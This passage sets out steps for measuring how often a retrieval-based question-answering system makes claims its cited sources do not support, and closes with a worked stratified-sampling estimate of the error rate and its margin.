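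3. Give annotators exactly the evidence that the scorer will receive, including every passage a sentence cites. Have at least two people label each claim independently, without seeing a model's verdict, and keep their separate votes.
4. Run several kinds of scorer on the same claims, such as shared words, an entailment model, a trained checker and a prompted judge. Leave out any scorer that the system already uses to choose its citations.
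5. Choose the scorer and its cut-off on half the questions, then test them on the other half. Splitting by question keeps claims from one answer out of both halves. Report separately how many supported and unsupported claims the scorer recognises.
6. Repeat the check after any change to the search step, the language model or the documents.

To estimate the system's error rate, annotators can label one random sample of the claims that the scorer flagged and another of the claims it accepted. Let f be the share of all claims that it flagged, e₁ the share of the flagged sample that people find unsupported, and e₂ the share of the accepted sample that they find unsupported. Then

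error rate = f × e₁ + (1 − f) × e₂.

Suppose the scorer flags 16% of claims, and people find 44% of the flagged sample and 3.6% of the accepted sample unsupported. The estimated share of unsupported claims is then 0.16 × 0.44 + 0.84 × 0.036, or about 10%. Unlike the correction that Godbole and Jia tested, this method doesn't assume that the scorer makes mistakes at the same rate as on some earlier system.

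With 100 claims in each sample, the 95% interval would extend about 3.4 points either side of the estimate, or further if errors cluster in particular answers. Labelling another 200 accepted claims would reduce this margin to 2.4 points, while labelling another 200 flagged claims would reduce it only to 3.2. Most of the extra labelling should therefore go to claims the scorer accepted.
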